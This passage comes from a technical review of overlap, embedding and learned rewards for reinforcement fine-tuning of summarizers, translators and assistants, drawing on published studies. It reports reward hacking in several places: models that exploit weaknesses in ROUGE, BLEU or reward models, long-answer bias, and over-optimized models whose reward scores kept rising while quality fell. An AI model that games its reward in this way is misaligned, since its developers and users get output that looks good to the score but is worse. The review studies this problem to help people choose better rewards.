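where L_ML is the ordinary likelihood loss and γ is 0.9984. The likelihood loss therefore has a weight of only 0.0016. Google had also used a mixture, with a weight of 0.017 on likelihood and 1 on the reward, though its stated purpose was to stabilize training.

The likelihood loss has more influence than its weight of 0.0016 suggests. The reward's push on each word is multiplied by the difference between the sample's ROUGE score and the baseline's. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the sample beats the baseline by 0.05, that multiplier is about 30 times the likelihood weight. As the model becomes more certain, its samples resemble the baseline more closely and the difference shrinks, but the likelihood weight stays the same. The reward's push also changes direction, because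 a sample with a broken ending sometimes outscores the baseline and sometimes doesn't, while the likelihood loss always pushes towards the wording of the reference.

The likelihood loss directly affects grammar. Whenever a reference contains "has" followed by a verb, the loss makes a verb more probable after "has" and every other continuation, including a full stop, less probable. ROUGE has no comparable term, because it gives the whole summary one score that barely depends on whether a sentence is complete. Paulus and colleagues expected this. They argued that a language model measures readability better than n-gram overlap does, and likelihood training in effect trains a language model.

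The fix reduced the gain in ROUGE-L. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, training on ROUGE-L alone had raised the score by 3.6 points, and the mixed model kept 1.4 of them. On a second dataset, from the *New York Times*, it kept 2.7 of 2.9 points. Paulus and colleagues collected readability ratings only for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so it is unclear whether the mixed model's *New York Times* summaries were also readable.

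The mixed model still made factual errors. Its summary of the Button article is much easier to read, but it includes the claim that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the 11 races belong to the rivalry between Hamilton and Rosberg. Likelihood training does little to prevent such mistakes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that this training doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym from the reference. Overlap scores don't distinguish them either, so adding the two together doesn't solve the problem.

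The likelihood loss pulls the model towards the reference texts, whereas the KL penalty in current methods pulls it towards its own earlier behaviour. Either should discourage broken sentences if the starting model was fluent. But the likelihood loss only trains the model to continue the reference's own words, so it doesn't cover what happens after the model has written a few odd words itself, which is exposure bias again. A KL penalty computed on the model's own samples does cover those situations. Microsoft's documented settings for reinforcement jobs don't include a likelihood term, so its customers would presumably have to protect fluency through the grader.

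### A mixture that failed

Two years later, the same method failed badly. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) trained a stronger summarizer on the same news articles. All their reinforcement runs used a mixed loss, including the one with ROUGE-L as the reward, but they don't clearly state the mixing weight for that run.

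One study compared ROUGE with a reward based on question answering. Software makes questions from a text by blanking out names, and a second model tries to fill in the blanks by reading the summary. One score measures how well the model's answers match the missing names. Another, called confidence, is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles.

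| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and both answer scores, equal weights | 43.36 | 18.06 | 38.33 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| The same three, fitted weights | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

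Training on ROUGE-L raised the ROUGE-L score by more than four points but lowered the readability rating from 7.07 to 2.14. Raters gave the human summaries 7.27. The answer-matching score also fell, from 14.91 to 13.64. Scialom and colleagues report that these summaries often began sensibly but drifted into meaningless text as they grew longer. They attribute this to the model losing what it had learned from likelihood training as training on ROUGE raised its score.

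It is unclear why the mixture worked at Salesforce and failed here. One difference is that Paulus and colleagues replaced a quarter of the reference words in the input with the model's own predictions during likelihood training, which gave their model some practice at continuing from its own mistakes. A lack of such practice may explain why the output here decayed late, after the model had written many words of its own. But nobody tested this, and a different mixing weight could explain the result equally well.

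In the run that collapsed, ROUGE-2 fell by 1.5 points while the other two ROUGE scores rose. Breaking a text into fragments preserves single words and loosely ordered sequences but disrupts pairs of adjacent words. A customer who trains on ROUGE-L could also record ROUGE-2 as an easy warning sign, but it is not reliable, because Paulus and colleagues saw ROUGE-2 rise by almost a point while readability fell to 4.18.

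The last two rows of the table compare a model trained with equal weights to one trained with weights that Scialom and colleagues fitted to human ratings. The fitted weights gave ROUGE-L a smaller share of the total. Scored with the fitted formula, the two models were nearly identical, at 136.43 for equal weights and 136.40 for fitted ones. Yet three readers rated them a full point apart on readability, a difference the formula did not capture even though it was fitted to human ratings.

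### How often ROUGE picks the better summary

ROUGE, like METEOR, ranks whole systems better than it ranks single outputs. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured how well the overlap metrics perform on single summaries. They used an existing collection of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with overall quality ratings from five crowd workers per summary.

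| Metric | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.256 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.311 |
| METEOR | 0.305 |

These are rank correlations, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Böhm and colleagues also tested whether ROUGE-L could identify good summaries, which they defined as those that had an average rating of at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ranked among the top two of the five for their article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L classified as good met both conditions, and ROUGE-L missed 57% of those that did.

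A correlation can be turned into a rate of correct choices. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the metric orders a random pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For an r of 0.3 this is about 60%, compared with 50% for random choice. The figure is only a rough guide, because the real data may not be normally distributed. About 60% may be enough to train a model, unless the errors consistently favour one kind of summary.

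Length and repetition seem to have been errors of that kind. Böhm and colleagues compared three systems that build summaries by copying whole sentences from the article. The system with the highest ROUGE scores got an average rating of 1.66 on a scale from 1 to 3, the second highest got 2.27, and the lowest got 2.52. The first system's summaries were the longest, at about 95 tokens against 83 and 86. Four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences, while the other two systems produced no duplicates. Because it could copy only whole sentences, it could not write fragments, and training on ROUGE apparently raised its scores by making it select extra sentences.

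The systems differed in more than their rewards, so a second comparison used the same system and changed only the reward, from ROUGE to a model that Böhm and colleagues had trained to predict the human ratings. Reinforcement learning trained the component that chose sentences, and a separate component, trained only by likelihood, rephrased them. The learned reward lowered ROUGE-L from 38.5 to 37.5 and raised the average rating from 1.75 to 2.20. Raters preferred the summary from the system trained on the learned reward for 75% of the documents and the one from the ROUGE-trained system for 15%. The test covered only 20 documents with three raters, but the difference in ratings was statistically significant.

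Some summaries also got their facts wrong. One article reported that after the boxer Floyd Mayweather turned up late for a workout, his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, promised to be on time, but the summary read "Mayweather has promised to be on time for the fight". The rephrasing component probably caused this error, and an overlap reward would barely have penalized it.

In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) found much the same pattern when they trained a system to write questions about a passage. They rewarded it with several automatic measures, including a classifier trained to tell its questions from human ones. Training raised the scores on these measures, but human judges did not find the questions better. They concluded that the system had learned to exploit weaknesses in its rewards. These rewards went beyond word overlap, so replacing BLEU or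 ROUGE with something more elaborate evidently does not guarantee that training will improve quality.

### Whether the reward did the work

All these accounts assume that the reward drove the changes. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) disputed this for translation in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They proved that one of the most common training methods does not maximize the expected reward, and found that others would take impractically long to converge. In their view, reinforcement learning is likely to help only where the model is already close to the right translation.

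The difficulty is that the method can reinforce only words that the model samples, and a likelihood-trained model concentrates its probability on a few words at each step. If the correct word has a probability of 0.001 at some point in the sentence, a batch of 15 samples has about a 1.5% chance of including it there. Meanwhile, the most probable words appear in almost every sample, and reinforcing them makes the distribution more peaked. Choshen and colleagues found that this sharpening could by itself account for gains in BLEU. A constant reward, which carries no information about quality, produced an improvement of similar size.

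That finding undermines the idea that a rise in BLEU shows the model learning from BLEU. It would also explain Google's result well, because raters would notice little difference if the model still mostly produced translations that were already probable before training. But the constant-reward result depends on how the method sets its baseline. With a constant reward and no baseline, every sampled word becomes more probable. Google subtracted the average reward of the samples, as GRPO does, so a constant reward would have produced no update.

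The argument also fits summarization badly. A model whose readability drops from 7.07 to 2.14 has moved far from its starting point, in a direction that raised ROUGE-L. Summaries may offer more to exploit because they run to several sentences and many different word sequences can match the reference. Large language models also start with useful probability on many more good answers than the translation models of 2019 did, so slow learning now protects less against gaming.

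Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran a test of summarization metrics without reinforcement learning. The model writes N summaries of a Reddit post, a metric scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever raises the score. Because the model never changes, any resulting fault must come from the metric rather than the training method.

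ROUGE was compared with reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two summaries a person will prefer. Each was used to pick the best of N sampled summaries. Picking the sample that ROUGE scored as most similar to the human-written reference did not consistently produce a better summary. As N grew, quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level, even though ROUGE had access to the reference and the reward models saw only the post and the summary.

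ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. When labellers compared two summaries from models with ordinary supervised training, ROUGE agreed with their choice about 57% of the time, close to the 60% implied by the correlations of Böhm and colleagues. For two summaries from a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Overlap can presumably distinguish a summary that covers the topic from one that misses it, but competent summaries differ in ways that overlap doesn't measure. A grader may therefore give useful guidance early in a training job and almost none later, while the software keeps reinforcing whichever answers score higher.

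Reward models did better on errors that word overlap misses. In one test, Stiennon and colleagues reversed who did what to whom in human-written summaries. The smaller reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the larger one did so 97.2% of the time. If the reversal only swaps two names, each word appears as often as before, so ROUGE-1 gives both versions the same score.

The reward models were biased toward longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Learned rewards could also fail under heavy optimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, but the reward model's scores kept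 rising and eventually became negatively correlated with human preference.

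## When overlap rewards produce better answers anyway

The systems that failed between 2015 and 2020 were mostly small models built for a single task. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried BLEU again as a reward for modern general-purpose language models in *BLEUBERI*. Their models scored close to ones trained with a reward model, which is the best evidence so far that an overlap reward can improve answers.

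### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chang and colleagues began with a test that involved no training. They took 889 comparisons, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better answer. They had several language models write reference answers, then counted how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had picked.

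| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o was enough for more than 72%. Gemini was a stronger model than either but gave worse results, probably because its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU.

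These figures are much higher than the 57% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE. The comparisons were probably easier, since the two answers usually came from different chatbots and users had a clear favourite. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The better answer gave 6.1 billion and had a BLEU score of 0.18, while the worse one gave 6.955 billion and scored 0.10. During training, all the answers in a group come from the same model and tend to be more alike, so BLEU's accuracy there is probably below 74%.

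### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues assembled 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, each with a reference answer. People wrote 45% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers ran the untrained model on every prompt and kept the 5,000 prompts where its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the model on these prompts for one pass with GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt and using smoothed BLEU as the only reward.

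The experiments used three base models, which had not yet had the usual training as assistants. Llama-3.1-8B followed instructions so poorly that it first needed supervised training on all 50,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 mini judged the models' answers on four benchmarks of user requests (MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench), and the table gives the average over the four.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
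|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, supervised start only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models, and the random reward did not produce similar gains, so the BLEU score must have carried useful information. At least for these models, this answers Choshen and colleagues' objection that gains from BLEU training may have little to do with BLEU.

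With an equal number of update steps, supervised training on the references did better than training with the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. A customer with good references could therefore get similar results from the simpler method.

In a small human evaluation, two co-authors who had not seen any outputs before compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as better or tied in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5%, so if that annotator called more than 5% of the pairs ties, the BLEU-trained model's answers lost more often than they won. The results suggest that the two models were roughly comparable, and they show no sign of the broken sentences that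 ROUGE-L produced in summaries.

Factual accuracy also held up. An automatic checker, VeriScore, extracted claims from the Qwen2.5-7B models' answers and searched the web for support. The BLEU-trained model scored higher than the other two on two sets of questions and about the same as the reward-model version on a third. But VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question.

After training with BLEU as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain that word. Chang and colleagues doubt that this is reward hacking, since the word rarely earns a match. The version trained with a reward model began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Because GRPO reinforces whole answers, such an opener can become more common without contributing to the score.

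### ROUGE-L on models that already follow instructions

A month later, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported a less encouraging result. The University of Maryland group, which included *BLEUBERI*'s first author, Yapei Chang, trained the assistant versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on about 29,500 prompts that call for long answers. The references came from Reddit explanations, web documents, and an older OpenAI model.

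They compared four rewards: ROUGE-L; BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings; GRM-Llama-3B, a reward model that sees only the prompt and the answer; and their own 150-million-parameter model, PrefBERT. They trained PrefBERT on 19,000 examples to predict the rating, from 1 to 5, that an answer would get when compared with a reference. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers on the same scale. Four of the researchers also rated the 3B models' answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

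| Reward | GPT-4, 1.5B | GPT-4, 3B | Human, 3B | Words per answer, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Supervised training instead | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

By GPT-4's ratings, training with ROUGE-L made both models worse, especially the smaller one. Human raters scored the 3B model 0.10 higher than before training, but a difference that small on 150 prompts could easily be chance. PrefBERT scored higher than ROUGE-L with both GPT-4 and the human raters. The size of its lead among human raters is uncertain because its published overall score of 3.36 is lower than its score on each of the three datasets (3.50 to 3.60), which is impossible for an average.

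The model trained with the ROUGE-L reward often gave generic answers. When asked to sort three AI technologies into categories, it tended to define them instead. It also repeated 8.6% of its word pairs, up from 4.7% before training. Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak, since the average ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training.

That explanation is doubtful because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the study by Liang, Li and colleagues, includes a prompt that asks for 66 words. A 688-word answer that a person rated 1 scored 0.06 on ROUGE-L, and a 58-word answer rated 4 scored 0.08. In a group of just these two answers, GRPO would give them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0 and 1. A more likely problem is that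 many differences of this size reflect wording rather than quality.

### Reward models have biases too

The reward model, GRM-Llama-3B, got the worst human rating of the four rewards. It favoured long answers, and by step 60 the 3B model trained with it was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens, yet GPT-4 gave that model the highest score. Overlap rewards therefore shouldn't be compared with an ideal judge. Another language model judged all four *BLEUBERI* benchmarks, so those scores may be biased as well. Length alone doesn't explain them, because on Qwen2.5-7B one pass of supervised training produced the longest answers but scored lower than training with BLEU.

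Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers on evaluation metrics and researchers on reward models are studying the same problem separately. Fewer than 10% of the papers each group cites come from the other. Metrics researchers showed years ago that training on word overlap can produce disfluent text full of relevant words, and that metrics based on meaning reduce this problem. Reward-model researchers have found reward models that favor long answers, confident-sounding answers, and style over content. Both kinds of scorer learn or contain spurious correlations with features that often accompany quality but aren't part of it.

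Metric researchers also pay more attention to calibration, meaning whether the size of a score difference matches the difference in quality. According to Gehrmann, reward-model benchmarks mostly check only whether the best answer gets the highest score. Calibration matters for GRPO because the spacing of scores within a group determines the advantages.

Combining BLEU with a reward model should help if the two make different mistakes. In the Chatbot Arena test, their average agreed with users more often than either alone. But when Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on this average, using the 1,000 hardest prompts, the model scored 43.9, compared with 45.3 when trained on BLEU alone and 44.1 when trained on the reward model alone.

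### Why BLEU worked in one study and ROUGE-L failed in the other

The choice of prompts had the largest effect of anything Chang and colleagues tested. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 1,000 prompts that differed in how well the base model had scored on BLEU. The hardest set raised the benchmark average from 34.3 to 45.3, a random set to 40.7 and a medium set to 38.8. The easiest set lowered it to 33.4. They didn't test why, but a plausible reason is that the base model often failed to answer hard prompts. When asked for newspaper headlines about bio-energy, for example, it produced Python code mixed with Korean. BLEU can easily separate such an output from a real attempt. On easy prompts, most of the answers are already reasonable, and BLEU mainly rewards phrasing similar to the reference answer.

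The same reasoning would explain the effect of the starting model. Chang and colleagues started from base models, which had a lot to learn about following instructions, while Li and colleagues started from finished assistants. A later test supports this explanation. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) applied GRPO with BLEU to the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, and its average on five benchmarks fell from 40.9 to 39.4. ArenaHard improved from 34.3 to 39.6, but IFEval, which tests explicit instructions such as word limits, fell from 76.8 to 69.2. Training with a reward model instead raised the average to 44.3. No study has trained the base and assistant versions of one model on the same overlap reward and prompts, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

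The model's general capability seems to matter too. Training with BLEU as the reward added 10.3 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score but only 3.7 to Qwen2.5-3B's, and training with ROUGE-L lowered GPT-4's ratings of the 1.5B assistant more than its ratings of the 3B one.

Chang and colleagues compared references from different sources on the 1,000 hardest prompts. Training on the original references gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 42.9 for references from o4-mini and 42.4 for those from Claude. Gemini's references gave only 34.6, barely better than the untrained model. They averaged about 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training. An answer at that limit would have its score multiplied by a brevity penalty of about 0.73, so longer answers would have kept scoring higher whether or not they were better. Using five references per prompt gave 44.2, no better than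 the original single reference, even though extra references had improved agreement with users.

Poor references may also explain much of the damage in the Maryland study. Supervised training on them lowered GPT-4's rating of the 3B model from 3.59 to 2.59, which suggests the references were worse than what the model could already write. Matching them more closely would hardly improve its answers. In *BLEUBERI*, by contrast, supervised training on the references raised the average for all three models.

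Nobody has properly tested whether a short run prevents gaming. The 1,000-prompt run did slightly better than the 5,000-prompt one, 45.3 against 44.6, so most of the benefit apparently comes early. The Maryland runs involved about 118,000 scored answers, compared with 40,000 in the main *BLEUBERI* runs. This is consistent with longer training doing harm, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that. The role of the KL penalty is also conjecture. Li and colleagues included one, and ROUGE-L still wasn't a useful reward.

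The type of task probably matters, but the only evidence here is BLEU's agreement with users. Agreement was highest on writing and code and low on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different. No experiment trained separate models on each type of task.

### When a customer could expect an overlap reward to help

An overlap reward is most promising when the model's current answers fail in ways that change much of the text, such as using the wrong format, leaving out whole sections or ignoring the request. It is a poor choice when good and bad answers differ only by a dose, a name or the word "not". A customer can check this by sampling pairs of answers from the model to be trained, asking experts to choose the better answer in each pair and counting how often the metric agrees. If the metric agrees with the experts no more often than a rule that always picks the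 longer answer, it is unlikely to be worth training on.

The references should be better than the model's own answers and have the form and length that the customer wants. In *Med-U1* (2025), a project on medical reasoning, the model answered a question about the weight of a fetus relative to the placenta with just the ratio. BLEU gave the answer 0.01 because the reference was a full sentence, and the project switched to a mixture of exact match and ROUGE-L. Where long answers have many acceptable wordings, better evidence supports using a scorer trained on human ratings, such as PrefBERT. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes POLAR, another learned model that scores answers against a reference, as a natural fit for reinforcement fine-tuning.

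A short supervised run on the same references takes little compute and can serve as a first test. If the answers get worse, the references are probably unsuitable for an overlap reward too. If the answers improve, the customer may not need reinforcement fine-tuning.

Overlap rewards are less suited to hosted services than to the setting in *BLEUBERI*. The models that OpenAI and Microsoft have offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini and GPT-5, are already trained as assistants and reason before they answer. When Chang and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B reason first and applied BLEU only to the final answer, its average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6, although they also halved the batch size in that run. This suggests that customers of these services should expect little general improvement from an overlap reward. The most likely exception is a house style or document format that the model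 doesn't yet know and that the references follow consistently.

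## Why embedding similarity misses negation and factual errors

Unlike word overlap, embedding similarity can be high for two sentences that share no words. But many embedding models also place a sentence very close to its own negation, much as the overlap metrics favoured the aspirin answer without "not". A wrong number often changes the embedding even less than a negation does.

### What cosine similarity measures

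An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers of fixed length, usually several hundred or a few thousand. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. For two texts with embeddings x and y, the cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖x‖ is the length of the arrow. The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

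Training determines the direction of each embedding vector. Early methods learned from word co-occurrence, so they gave similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "increase" and "decrease". Newer models mostly learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer. Training moves the vectors in a pair closer together and away from those of other texts, most of which are about something else. A model can do well at this by recognizing the topic. A sentence and its negation share a topic, so training does little to separate them unless the data includes such pairs as wrong matches.

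Some models do learn from such pairs. In natural language inference data, people have labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and training can push the embeddings of contradictory sentences apart. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested how well embedding models retrieve fact-checks for edited claims. Sentence-T5, which was trained mainly on inference data, did much worse when the claim was negated. A grader needs this sensitivity to negation, even though it is a drawback in a search tool.

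A more basic objection to cosine similarity is that its value can be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommendation models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their two vectors. Under one common training objective, only the dot products matter. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. If we divide the second entry of every item vector by 10 and multiply the second entry of every user vector by 10, all the predictions stay the same, but the items become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), whose cosine is 0.98. Training could have produced either set of vectors, and so either cosine.

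Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models and only expect similar problems in deep ones. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem disappears if training forces every vector to have length 1, because the rescaled vectors would no longer meet that requirement. He gives sentence-transformers, a widely used family of text-embedding models, as an example. If he is right, their cosines are well defined but may still fail to reflect negation. Switching to Euclidean distance wouldn't help. Bouhsine shows that for vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so both rank answers identically.

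### Why unrelated texts rarely score near zero

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared embedding models with human ratings on STSB, a standard collection of sentence pairs. For pairs rated between 0 and 0.2, most models gave cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 models gave 0.6 to 1. A likely reason is that training only requires the right match to score higher than the wrong ones, whatever the absolute scores. The benchmark doesn't penalize this because it measures the correlation between cosines and ratings.

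An average reward of 0.75 may mean very little, because answers on the wrong topic could earn it with an E5 embedding model. This also makes a pass mark hard to choose, since a cutoff that works for one embedding model may accept every answer scored with another.

The high floor does less harm in GRPO, where stretching the range from 0.7–1 to 0–1 would leave the advantages unchanged. An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. For example, if the reference is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a headline from Cao's tests, the model gte-base gives its negation a cosine similarity of 0.94 and a good paraphrase 0.82. If a third answer is off topic and scores 0.50, the advantages are +1.01 for the negation, +0.36 for the paraphrase and −1.36 for the off-topic answer, so training still reinforces the paraphrase. Once the model stops producing off-topic answers, the negation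 gets +1 and the paraphrase −1, so training suppresses the correct answer.

### Tests with negated sentences

The paraphrase in this example is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated 0.96 for similarity. Cao compared its cosine with that of the negated headline for nine models, including these five:

| Model | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
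| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

None of the nine scored the paraphrase higher. Results were better on the full STSB training set, for which Cao generated the negations with a rule-based tool. Among pairs that people rated between 0.8 and 1, the second sentence scored higher than the negation about 77% of the time. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation scored higher slightly more than half the time. Many correct answers in a training run would probably fall in this middle group, because they omit or add a detail.

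Some embedding models still missed negation in 2026 tests. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changed "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.96 under SONAR, a sentence-embedding model, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared the effect of negation with that of edits that keep the meaning, and found that only some models separated the two.

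*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a production system that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning, flagging any rewrite that scored below 0.60. The system flagged none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias tested. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, while faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. A stricter cutoff would hardly have helped, because the two ranges overlap almost completely.

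Part of this failure comes from word overlap. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but often restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's data, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, and a full restatement about 6%. Frias therefore also built a set of pairs in which reversals and restatements had equal overlap. Frias used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful version scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal, where 0.5 is chance.

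Frias compared reversals that kept the original wording with restatements that changed it. AUROC was at most 0.04 for every model and task, so the reversal almost always scored higher than the restatement. When overlap in wording was equal, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two best models reached 0.79 to 0.90 on complete reversals against paraphrases at high overlap. Those models evidently represent negation, but differences in wording can hide it. The audited system's own model stayed near chance even when overlap was equal.

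Both situations can occur in a training group. If a model's answers differ by one word, a good embedding model will often score the right one higher. But a wrong answer that copies the references' usual phrasing will probably outscore a right answer that is worded differently. Frias's evidence is limited, since each category contained only 10 pairs, one model generated them and one person labelled them.

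Turning cosine similarity into a pass/fail check doesn't solve the problem. Frias also tested a ready-made answer grader from LlamaIndex, a software library, which accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. Depending on the embedding model, the grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, and it accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.

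### Numbers, names and roles

Changed numbers can be harder to detect than negation. For the system Frias audited, AUROC was 0.43 to 0.44 for negation but only 0.07 to 0.16 for changed quantities or units. Weakening "must" to "should" was about as hard to detect, with an AUROC of 0 to 0.125.

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, give the clearest comparison between kinds of error. They tried to make two models more sensitive to negation by training them further on sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. The first, NegMPNet, started from all-mpnet-base-v2, an embedding model in the sentence-transformers family. The second, NegBLEURT, started from a small version of BLEURT, a model that uses the reference to predict how a person would rate an output.

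They then measured how much each scorer's score dropped when a translation contained a particular error. The values below are relative drops, so a higher value means greater sensitivity. BLEURT-20 is a larger, standard version of BLEURT.

| Change to the translation | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.64 |
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
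| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gender changed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Words swapped | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

With the original embedding model, a wrong number lowers the score only about a hundredth as much as an unrelated sentence does. If the answers in a group also differ in phrasing, the drop is probably too small to affect which one scores highest.

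The extra training made both scorers much more sensitive to negation and to antonyms, although the data consisted mainly of simple negations with "not". It barely changed their sensitivity to numbers, and NegMPNet became less sensitive to replaced names than the model it started from. NegMPNet also got worse at search, where its benchmark score fell from 43.1 to 36.1. A customer who chooses an embedding model for its handling of negation therefore still has to test it on numbers and names.

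Reversed roles are a similar case. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The snake bites the tiger", paraphrased as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". The paraphrase shares only the word "tiger" with the original, while "The tiger bites the snake" has exactly the same words but reverses who bites whom. The last row of the table suggests that such a swap would hardly change an embedding model's similarity score. That evidence is indirect, because the row is about words swapped in translations, which may garble a sentence without reversing its roles.

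### BLEURT as a training reward

BLEURT seems better suited to grading than a plain cosine, because its developers trained it on human ratings of translations. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, used it to train systems that translate into English from four languages. For each source sentence, the system produced 10 candidate translations and BLEURT scored them. The loss used only the best and the worst:

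L = max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst))

where s is the translation model's own score for a candidate and m is a margin. Training raises the best candidate and lowers the worst until the gap between them reaches m.

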